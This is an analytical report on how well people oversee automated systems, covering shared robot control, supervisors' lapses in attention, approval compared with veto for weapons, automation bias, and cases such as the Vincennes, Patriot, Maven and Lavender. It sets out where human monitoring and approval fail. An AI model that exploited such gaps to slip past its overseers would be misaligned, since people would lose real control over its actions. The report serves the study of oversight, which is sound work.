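Flip-Team's penalty was 6 percent lower than that of constant human control and 11 percent lower than that of constant autonomy. Calling in the person whenever the error grew large worked worst, because this rule did not account for the penalty for each change of control or whether the person was likely to act.

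The "human" in the simulation was a second controller rather than a person. It corrected errors faster at a higher cost, and the researchers programmed its chances of overriding. Control switched an average of 1.8 times during the three-second descent, which would be hard for a real pilot to follow. Estimating *p* for a real operator would also be difficult, because the proposed method counts how often the operator overrides, and someone who rarely does so may be inattentive or may be working with a machine that rarely needs correcting.

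### An override that stays within limits

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, combine blending with switching. Their two-armed robot drills holes, places brackets and drives screws on a mock building façade, while an operator guides it through a virtual-reality headset. Engineers set the blending weights in advance for each stage of the job, rather than having the software infer them from the operator's behavior. For drilling, the operator chooses the spot, brings the drill close and withdraws it afterward, while the robot aligns the drill precisely and makes the hole.

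If the operator squeezes a grip button, the operator's command replaces the blend. This keeps the arm from creeping, since the robot's command no longer counts. The operator's command still passes through the same safety filter as the robot's, which limits force, speed and where the arms can move. Only these limits and the emergency stop can override the operator. The top speed is 0.15 meters per second when the operator steers, and 0.08 while the tool is touching something.

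At 0.08 meters per second, pulling the drill out of a hole 50 millimeters deep takes at least 0.6 seconds, however hard the operator pulls. That probably helps a beginner holding a drill against a wall, because a panicked jerk could do more damage than the original problem. But the limits could be harmful in an emergency the engineers didn't foresee. For example, if the arm had pinned someone against the wall, the operator could stop it but couldn't pull it away quickly.

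Ten people who had never operated a robot this way each drilled ten holes by remote control and ten with shared control. The robot also drilled 100 holes automatically, following a fixed program. The researchers then repeated the shared and automatic trials in worse conditions:

| Successful drilling attempts | Remote control | Shared control | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 53% | 82% | 96% |
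| Dim light | – | 80% | 75% |
| A quarter of the target hidden | – | 81% | 91% |
| Three-quarters of the target hidden | – | 73% | 33% |
| Other objects moving nearby | – | 74% | 42% |

Shared control did 14 percentage points worse in normal conditions but 40 points better when most of the target was hidden, because the operator could recognize the spot and correct the robot's aim. It also lowered the operators' average workload rating from 61.7 out of 100 with remote control to 32.9.

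The advantage over automation may not last. The automatic mode followed preset waypoints and couldn't replan, so a robot with better vision and planning might cope with a hidden target by itself. The comparison with remote control might also change with experienced operators.

### Whether people still feel in control

People can object to help even when it works. Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues tested how it changes as the robot's share of control grows. They had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a can, with *α* set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, without telling them the value. Afterward, participants rated how much they felt they controlled the arm and caused its movements.

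As the robot's share rose, the arm's path got shorter, but their ratings fell. Wrong guesses about the target can't explain the drop, because the software had the correct can from the start. Even when *α* was 1, the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, so deciding when the arm moves evidently isn't enough to make people feel in control of where it goes.

When *α* differed by 0.1 between two attempts, most participants said the robot had helped equally. They became reliably better at telling the attempts apart only when the difference reached about 0.2. A designer could therefore raise the robot's share in small steps without the operator noticing, which keeps the assistance smooth but makes it hard for people to tell how much control they have left.

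One reply is to let people choose *α*, as the same participants could in a second experiment, using a dial that started at 0.5. In two-thirds of the 192 attempts they left the dial alone once the arm was moving, and in just over half the average *α* stayed at or near 0.5. They may have liked an even split, or found the dial one more thing to think about. Either way, whoever chose the starting value strongly influenced how the participants and the robot divided control.

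Collier and colleagues also suggest monitoring the angle between the person's commanded direction and the arm's actual movement. If the person commands a move to the right and the robot commands one forward at the same speed, the arm moves at 45 degrees to the person's command when *α* is 0.5 and at 72 degrees when *α* is 0.75. Larger angles were associated with a weaker sense of agency, so a system could reduce its help when the angle grows. The researchers caution that people with disabilities, who are among the most likely users of such arms, may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied on average with manual control than with full autonomy, although autonomy took much less effort.

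More help from a robot doesn't always make people feel less in control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had three groups of ten people use a pair of remote arms to move blocks and test tubes. The first group worked unaided. In the second, the positions of the arms and objects determined when help started. In the third, software monitored each person's face, pulse and arm movements for signs of frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness. After a full second of such signs, one of the arms took over and moved toward an object by itself. People in the third group rated their overall control at 7.4 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for those who worked unaided. They may have felt more in control because the task went better.

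The emotion-reading probably contributed little. Its estimates matched the participants' own descriptions only 25.9 percent of the time. Since people mostly described themselves as focused, software that always guessed "focused" would probably have scored higher. The groups were also small, and each had different people.

### When person and robot pull against each other

A person who notices the robot going the wrong way will usually push harder against it. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes users fighting the assistance, which adds to their workload. Dragan and Srinivasa also saw this, but they treat the resistance as useful information. As the person steers away from the wrong object, the software lowers its confidence in its guess and reduces the robot's share of control.

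*BlenDAgger* (2026) builds this into the arbitration rule. The person's command gets more weight when the two commands diverge, when the robot's software has low confidence, or when the person pushes hard. The weights change gradually so that the person has time to react.

The person and the robot may disagree because the robot has misread the goal or because the person's hand has slipped. The robot should give way in the first case and hold its course in the second, but the joystick signal may look the same for the first fraction of a second. A rule that always gives way to a hard push will also give way to a spasm or a stumble, when help would be most useful. This is a good reason to back any blending rule with physical limits, as the construction robot does.

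A few participants in Dragan and Srinivasa's study didn't notice the disagreement and followed the robot's movements without realizing that they were no longer steering. That is harmless while the robot is right, but if the arm knocks over a bottle, the operator may not know whether to correct their own steering or the robot's. A log of both commands and *α* would help, but it wouldn't settle the question, because the operator's command was partly a reaction to what the robot had just done.

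Designers' most promising answer is to let people feel the robot's contribution. In haptic shared control, the robot pushes on the handle the operator holds. Suppose the software pulls the handle toward a planned path like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter. An operator who strays by 1 centimeter feels a pull of 2 newtons, about the weight of an apple. They can give in to the pull or push through it, and the robot's arm follows their hand either way. This combines the human and robot inputs at the handle, where the operator can feel any conflict between them, instead of in software after the operator has given a command.

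Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, using a handheld device connected to a simulated surgical robot. Participants had to guide an instrument along a wire without touching it. A guiding force that grew in proportion to the error significantly reduced contacts and time taken. A more elaborate version, in which the spring became stiffer, showed only a weak trend towards the same improvements. Ratings of agency were somewhat better with guidance, but the difference could have been due to chance. *HARMONI* (2025) also found that force cues helped 20 participants follow a path more closely without adding to their stress.

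The handle's movement can also show who is in control. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people concentrating on the camera view missed the on-screen messages announcing the robot's help, which led to minor struggles over control. The handle also moved by itself whenever the robot took over its arm, but this physical cue evidently didn't prevent every struggle.

People may need practice to interpret force feedback from a robot. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) compared a controller that passed on the forces acting on a robot arm with one that didn't. Most of the 20 volunteers had never used a robot, and the novices who noticed a difference tended to describe the force as "resistance". The few volunteers with experience recognized it as information about what the arm was touching and preferred to have it.

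Force guidance also depends on the quality of the plan behind it. Varga and colleagues note that inaccurate guidance can make people perform worse, which is a particular concern in surgery because anatomy varies between patients. A surgeon can push through a force that points the wrong way, but only after recognizing the error.

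## Can a supervisor stay aware enough to step in?

A supervisor with a veto may not have touched the controls for an hour, unlike a surgeon who has a hand on the instrument while pushing through a misleading force. However well the stop button works, the veto does little good if the supervisor can't keep track of what the machine is doing.

### Why awareness falls when a machine does the work

People who have been watching an automatic system are often slow to take over when it fails, or can't take over at all. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is a little confusing, because such a supervisor is usually on the loop but has lost track of the situation.

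Lack of practice is one cause, as Bainbridge argued, and lack of feedback is another. Someone who holds a ship in place by hand learns from every gust how the ship responds and how much power is left. On many offshore vessels, a computer holds the ship in place by adjusting the thrusters. If the wind rises, the computer uses more power and the ship stays where it is, so the operator may see nothing unusual until the thrusters reach their limit and the ship starts to drift.

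Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, interviewed two experienced operators of such ships. The operators watch for telltale changes in the readings and try to spot trouble before an alarm sounds. This is hard to keep up, given Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events. People also miss surprisingly large changes in scenes they are looking at, and greatly overestimate how well they would notice them. Most supervisors have other work too, so they have to figure out what has changed each time they return to the screen.

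In an experiment on interruptions, 22 students monitored nine readings on a simulated ship for about five minutes, until an alarm sounded and they had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. When students watched throughout, they chose correctly 80 percent of the time and took about 15 seconds. When they spent the last two minutes or so on another task, they chose correctly 58 percent of the time and took 26 seconds. The students were beginners and the trials were short, so the experiment shows the effect of looking away but not of skills fading over months.

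### Approval and veto compared

Researchers who study drone operators call approval "management by consent" and supervision with a veto "management by exception". In an early comparison by Ruff and colleagues, people searched for targets with several simulated vehicles. Management by consent had clear advantages over both management by exception and manual control, according to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*.

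An MIT experiment gave a different result. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy targets at set times. Events forced a change of plan seven times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one.

Three people worked in each of four modes. In manual mode, the computer listed the schedule in a table, and in timeline mode, it drew it as a chart. In advice mode, it also marked busy periods on the chart and suggested how to relieve them. Operators in these three modes had to arm and fire each weapon themselves within a 30-second window. In veto mode, the computer armed and fired on schedule, and the operator had 30 seconds after each notification to cancel.

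| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Veto | Advice |
| Time drones spent waiting for attention | Veto | Advice |
| Situational awareness, as rated by observers | Veto | Advice |
| Spare attention, judged by speed in answering messages | Timeline | Manual |
| Wrongly destroyed targets | Timeline and advice | Manual and veto |

With three people per mode, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. In the harder session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the advice group, but not significantly higher than the other two groups.

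The last row shows the veto's drawback. It counts wrongly destroyed targets, which were targets that new orders had taken off the list. The 12 participants made this mistake eight times, seven of them in the harder session. Each participant nominally had five chances to make it, so the overall rate was about 13 percent. The veto group made it more often than the timeline and advice groups, and the manual group made it most often, but the differences between modes were far from statistically significant.

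The overall score also makes the veto look better than it should. It deducted 45 points for a wrong strike, as many as an average target was worth. Someone who destroyed two more enemy targets than a colleague, but also one friendly target, would have scored higher. Few armies would accept that trade, and a heavier penalty might have changed the ranking.

People in veto mode correctly called off arming or firing on 13 occasions, but they used the cancel button for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues think this shows a deeper understanding of the mission, although they also think the group became complacent about weapons and left firing to the computer. These supervisors also had to reroute drones whenever the orders changed, which gave them a reason to follow events, so a supervisor whose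 only job is to veto might do worse.

Ruff's result and MIT's can both be true because the two studies compared different things. MIT's advice mode only roughly matches management by consent, since the computer suggested schedule changes but didn't propose each strike and wait for approval. The advice mode was also flawed because it marked trouble far ahead, which encouraged people to try to fix the whole schedule at once. They kept requesting delays for one target while other drones needed attention. Management by consent might have done better with a plainer display.

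The tasks differed too. In the MIT test, anyone who fired late missed the target, which favors a computer that always fires on time. Ruff's study varied the quality of the computer's advice, and having someone check before anything happens is presumably more useful when the advice is bad.

Both experiments are more than 20 years old, and MIT's drones followed a plan people had given them, while some current weapons recognize targets automatically. So the experiments are better evidence about how people divide their attention than about how often a supervisor would catch a modern system's mistakes.

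### Better on ordinary days, worse when something fails

Several later studies varied the amount of automation but did not repeat the comparison between approval and veto. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (2013), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 30 people manage a simulated convoy of three vehicles while looking for armed people on camera. In the most automated condition, software kept the vehicles properly spaced and suggested new routes, but a person still had to approve each one. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload, but people with strong spatial skills performed worse when it reached the highest level, while those with weaker spatial skills kept improving.

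In Onnasch and colleagues' (2014) meta-analysis of 18 experiments, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall as automation increased, but situational awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. These losses seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions.

An operator who approves a machine's proposed targets may lose awareness in much the same way as one who can only veto them, because the machine has still selected the action. The approving operator has one advantage, since the machine waits while they catch up.

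Engineers can't judge a supervisor's readiness by how well the system performs on a normal day. Suppose more automation cuts ordinary errors from 20 per 1,000 actions to five, but the share that the supervisor catches drops from 80 percent to 40. The number of errors that get through falls from four to three, which is still an improvement. But if the supervisor catches only 10 percent, 4.5 errors get through, more than before the change. The extra automation is worth having only if it reduces the number of errors that get through.

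### Four hours with little to do

Most experiments keep people busy for about half an hour. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise four slow simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for targets and tracked them largely by themselves. Participants had to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, identify up to four targets and approve any missile launch. On average, this work took less than 2 percent of their time. They sat in groups of three, with food, magazines, phones and internet access.

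Videos showed that the supervisors concentrated on the screen 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else 22 percent of the time, and paid no attention to it for the remaining 44 percent. Their concentration declined over the first three hours and then leveled off.

The participants' performance didn't necessarily suffer. Their results were both better and worse than those of people in an earlier, busier study. Five of them destroyed no hostile targets in four hours. The best performer concentrated 75 percent of the time and hardly spoke. The second-best spent about two hours in a political argument with his back to the screen, but turned round to check it about 42 times an hour.

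This is not encouraging for the veto, because Hart's vehicles could not fire without approval. No missiles were launched while people looked away. A supervisor who checks the screen 42 times an hour looks about every 86 seconds. If a weapon displayed each planned strike for 30 seconds before firing and sounded no alarm, that supervisor would see only about 35 percent of the strikes in time. The habits that made the runner-up successful could make him a poor safeguard in a veto system.

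People also made work for themselves, mostly by ordering extra searches and revising plans that didn't need it. They were busy 11 percent of the time, several times what the mission required. The busier ones found and destroyed targets faster, but they also interrupted the software's tracking of targets, which worked best when people watched it closely without interfering. Giving a bored supervisor more to do can therefore keep them alert and still make the system perform worse.

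### How many robots one person can handle

The usual measure of capacity is called fan-out. Activity time is how long a robot typically goes between one need for attention and the next, and interaction time is how long the person takes to deal with each need:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If each robot needs help once every 60 seconds and helping it takes 12 seconds, one person can handle 60 / 12 = 5 robots. This works only if the robots need help one at a time, and it keeps the person busy every second.

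Xu and colleagues used the formula to choose fleet sizes for their test of six pilots. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 24.81 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They call this an upper bound because real flights would involve delays, poor video and more risk than a simulator.

The pilots' awareness suggests that the practical limit is lower. The researchers paused the simulation and asked which drones had stopped, why, and how many more would stop soon. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pilots averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. Most of the drop came before the number of drones reached the formula's limit. Their awareness of the whole mission fell only from 0.76 to 0.70, so they still knew how the inspection was going even as they lost track of individual drones. That may be good enough for inspecting buildings, but someone deciding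 whether to veto a strike usually needs to know what one particular drone is doing.

Fan-out also omits the time a robot spends waiting because nobody has noticed that it needs help. In the MIT experiment, these waits made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, far more than waits while the operator dealt with another drone. Mitchell and colleagues propose a version of the formula that includes waiting. In the example above, an average wait of 8 seconds before each interaction would cut the number of robots from five to about three. They conclude that better automation can't remove the limit entirely, because someone still has to keep up with events.

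A bigger problem with using fan-out for a veto is that it counts only requests for help, and a drone that has made a mistake without detecting it doesn't ask for help. If a highly autonomous drone asks once an hour and helping it takes 12 seconds, the formula gives 3,600 / 12 = 300 drones. One person might well be able to answer requests from all 300, but could hardly notice that one of them was about to attack the wrong truck.

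The number of drones can also change suddenly during a mission. In an April 2026 experiment, Hunt and colleagues tested 16 people on swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by no more than two between clips, and 18 people on swarms of 8 to 24 with much larger changes. After a small decrease, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the swarm had been that size all along, as if some of the earlier strain remained. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. This pattern disappeared when the swarm changed by eight or more drones. Accuracy fell after big increases and rose after big decreases.

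The practical advice is to add drones a few at a time. But the experiment has serious limits as evidence about vetoes. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and with four colors to choose from, a guess would be right a quarter of the time. They also knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, whereas a real supervisor may watch for hours without seeing a mistake.

### What helps, and by how much

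The ship experiment tested an aid that placed an arrow beside any reading that had recently risen or fallen by a significant amount. After an interruption, the aid raised correct responses from 58 to 78 percent, almost to the level of students who had watched throughout. Students who hadn't looked away did slightly worse with the aid, but the difference was not significant.

The aid did much less for speed. Interrupted students still took about 24 seconds to respond correctly, compared with 26 without the arrows and 15 for those who had kept watching. The arrows showed what had changed, but the students still had to remember what they had been doing and decide what the changes meant. With 30 seconds to veto a strike, a supervisor who needed 24 seconds to catch up would have six left. (The tasks are different, so this is only a rough guide.)

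A better display can help more when the original is bad. Porat and colleagues worked with five experienced drone operators who each monitored the health of five simulated aircraft. At first, they could see only one aircraft's readings at a time and had to compare them with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, so a full round took about 25, and the operators noticed most faults late. The researchers then put all the readings on screen together and marked any outside the normal range. Checking an aircraft now took two minutes, and operators noticed a fault after five seconds on average. The results were about the same with ten aircraft.

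The new display improved the five participants' perception but not their understanding. It didn't help them find the source of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average. They all used each version in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement in perception.

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as conditions change. It can take over routine work when the operator is overloaded, and could hand work back when the operator seems bored. According to Porat and colleagues, one experiment found more potential benefit in adapting to the individual operator than in using group averages. In another, pilots could switch between four levels of control during a mission. The results were promising, and the pilots wanted even more flexibility. The ship experiment suggests a simpler use, which is to show the arrows only when someone returns from an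 interruption. Van der Kleij and colleagues propose studying this kind of aid but didn't test it.

All these aids depend on engineers knowing what to flag. Engineers can easily define a loss of thruster power in advance. But if a drone misclassifies a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, its readings may still be normal, and a display that marks only abnormal readings would not alert the supervisor to the error.

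### An experiment for today's systems

A useful test would have trained operators supervise a current targeting system in simulation. One group would have to approve each strike, while for the other group each strike would go ahead after 30 seconds unless somebody vetoed it. Both groups would need the same display and alerts. Shifts should last at least four hours, with ordinary interruptions, and the system should nearly always be right. The researchers would plant wrong strikes at unpredictable times and count how many of these the operators stopped, and how many correct strikes they blocked or delayed too long.

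Comparing how often two groups of supervisors stop wrong strikes would take far more data than the early studies collected. If one group stops 80 percent and the other 60 percent, researchers would need about 80 wrong strikes per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At one wrong strike per four-hour shift, the two groups together would need 160 shifts, or 640 hours. The MIT comparison covered 12 hours and eight errors. Researchers could use further shifts to test whether a change-detection aid narrows the gap, and how quickly performance drops as one person supervises more machines.

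Planting ten errors in each shift would make the experiment much cheaper, but operators would soon learn to expect them. The experiment would then no longer test whether people can stay alert for errors that almost never happen.

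## Does a person's approval add independent judgment?

A weapon that waits for approval gives its operator a chance to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose software recommends 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and a human in the loop must approve each strike. An operator who checks each target against other evidence might catch eight of the mistakes, while one who finds every recommendation plausible and approves it catches none.

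### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The second operator shows automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a school that the software has labeled a barracks. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by not checking for a school next to a real barracks. Asking for approval mainly helps with errors of commission, because it puts a specific recommendation in front of someone but doesn't prompt them to look for what the machine missed.

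The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is right. An operator who refused all 100 recommendations would prevent the 10 mistakes but also the 90 correct strikes.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both faults. The cadets used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft hidden.

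In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The cadets also learned whether this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

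| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| – from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates of 14 and 23 percent, a similar gap.) Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI hardly mattered to them. Among the public, neither the adviser's testing status nor whether it was an AI made a significant difference.

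The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They seem to give shares of all these rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed roughly 8 percent of the wrong advice and the public roughly 18 percent. The researchers got almost the same figures, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, when they analyzed only the wrong advice and allowed for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

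The figures for rejecting right advice probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. People counted as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who already had the right answer, and kept it when the AI agreed, may have counted as rejecting the advice. The researchers say they left out rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, but their totals suggest that they didn't. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of these, or 258 rounds, and the cadets supposedly rejected it in 229 of them, almost nine in ten. But they had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so most of these supposed rejections were probably cases in which a cadet had simply agreed with the AI.

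The gap between the public and the cadets in following wrong advice looks more reliable, but military training may not explain it. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways too. The public took part in 2022 in nine countries, while the cadets took part in 2025 in a single country. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, say they can't prove that training caused the gap.

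Real approvals are also likely to be harder than the ones in this experiment. The advice was wrong half the time, so people had good reason to doubt it. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets also chose an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software often sees the recommendation first. The experiment couldn't test errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

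### Two approvals and one source

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending only a civilian code. But the crew told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. He fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

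The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traced the mistake through several people. One operator left his equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds and seems to have picked up a military code from a plane on the ground, which he matched to the airliner. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was losing height, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking his own display, because he trusted the people reporting it. The captain, occupied with the speedboats, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

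Kahn and her co-authors cite the case in both papers as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output. This description is roughly right, but they go too far in claiming that Aegis identified the plane as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The system supplied the correct altitude and code, and people had to interpret them.

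It's also unclear whether anyone saw the correct altitude and chose not to believe it. The investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, favors later explanations based on information overload and awkward displays. The screens showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during a battle. An engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of altitude change.

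Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy historian's account, adds a mix-up over numbers. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. The captain asked about the old number and got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. (Ding treats this as possible but not established.)

The captain's commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, also approved the attack but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less could have stopped the attack, but he had no usable live data link, so he knew only what the crew of the Vincennes told him and couldn't check it. Meanwhile, Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides was watching the same plane on his own radar. He saw it climbing and concluded that it was an airliner. Carlson had no part in the decision, and according to Cox, he kept his conclusion to himself because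 he assumed that the Vincennes's crew had better information.

### How the Navy and the Army used similar machines

Crews of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can either approve each shot or supervise the system with a veto. They can also identify radar contacts themselves or leave that to the computer. In their 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services organized people around these functions.

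The Navy leaned toward human decisions. Several qualified officers and sailors would work on identifying a contact, and could do so even with the automatic functions on. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment that reads identification codes might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to the contact. But it also told them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and the right code didn't come back, so a crew could doubt its equipment and still be quick to fire.

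The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said that its training relied on rote drills instead of teaching crews to exercise judgment. Crews learned to react fast and trust the system. In some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, the system was in a mode that required a person to fire, and a person confirmed the wrong identification. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues called a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff "de facto a fully automated system".

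This comparison is good evidence that the same approval button can mean different things in different organizations. It can't show which service made fewer mistakes, because it relies on a few well-known accidents and doesn't count correct decisions. The Army had a reason for its default, since a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide.

### Maven and the school at Minab

Software now often speeds up the process that leads to a person's approval. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's best-known decision-support system, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut the time accurate targeting took by a factor of 100. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000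 support staff.

The United States used Maven heavily in its 2026 war with Iran. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks, and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that coordinating targeting in the region now took hours instead of weeks. He didn't say how long a person spent considering each target or how many recommendations people rejected, and he was making the case for expanding the system.

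According to Just Security, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. Working around the clock, one person would have had about 86 seconds to review each target, while 20 people splitting the work would have had nearly 29 minutes. Officers may also have studied many of the targets before the war. The pace is a reason to ask about the quality of the approvals, but without figures on how many people reviewed the targets and when, it doesn't show that the approvals lacked independent judgment.

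The people doing those reviews may have had many errors to catch. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. At that rate, someone who accepted every label from Maven would accept about 40 wrong ones in every 100. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software may well have improved since then, and mislabeling an object in an image does not mean striking it.

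In February 2026, early in the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Common Dreams reports that it killed at least 175 people, mostly children, and cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible. Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked the target.

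Nobody has publicly established that AI contributed to that mistake. CNN's Lyngaas, citing several unnamed sources, reports that AI tools including Anthropic's Claude flagged potential targets during the war, but this doesn't show that they flagged the school. According to Just Security, later reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, and the Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation.

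If that reporting is right, the approval failed even though information existed that should have prevented the strike. An AI recommendation based on the same outdated intelligence would have made matters worse, because a reviewer who checked the recommendation against that intelligence would have found that they agreed.

Congress has had trouble finding out what the approvals involved. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, is confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. He may be right, but that person could approve a target without verifying it.

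Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September 16, 2026, hearing where critics warned about the speed of AI targeting told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including the ethicist Joe Chapa and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Their warning fits the experiments and the accidents, but it is a judgment about risk and doesn't show how often officers in the Iran war approved targets without checking them.

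### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's military has used a decision-support system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected fighters and recommend targets. Early press reports said the people approving these recommendations had only seconds for each one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say in a footnote that this was probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post article and say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike, but they don't weigh the evidence for each account.

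The two accounts describe different problems. If operators had only seconds, they couldn't exercise much judgment, and more time might have helped. But more time might have changed little if commanders accepted a low level of confidence. Suppose the rules allow a strike on anyone the software rates as 90 percent likely to be a fighter, and the ratings are accurate. Among 1,000 people with that rating, about 100 are not fighters. An operator could spend an hour on each file, confirm that every rating is 90 percent, and approve all 1,000 strikes without breaking a rule.

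Kahn and colleagues would not call that automation bias, because the operator is following an instruction. The person who set the threshold exercised the judgment, and investigators who looked only at the operator would miss that.

### What makes an approval real

How much time a person needs depends on what they have to check. Ten seconds were enough for many cadets to compare a wing tip with a picture, but wouldn't be enough to find out whether a building had become a school since the last satellite image. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser could have checked the altitude in a few seconds but didn't.

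The person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine's recommendation. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. If the same software picks the building and estimates that it is empty, a reviewer who reads both results has consulted only one source.

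A machine's explanation is not a reliable substitute for independent judgment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of how people use AI advice and explanations when analyzing data. Some found that showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it for longer, while others found that this only added to their workload. The findings were also mixed on whether experts show automation bias. Most of the studies did not involve weapons, but they give little reason to assume that an explanation will help an officer judge a target better.

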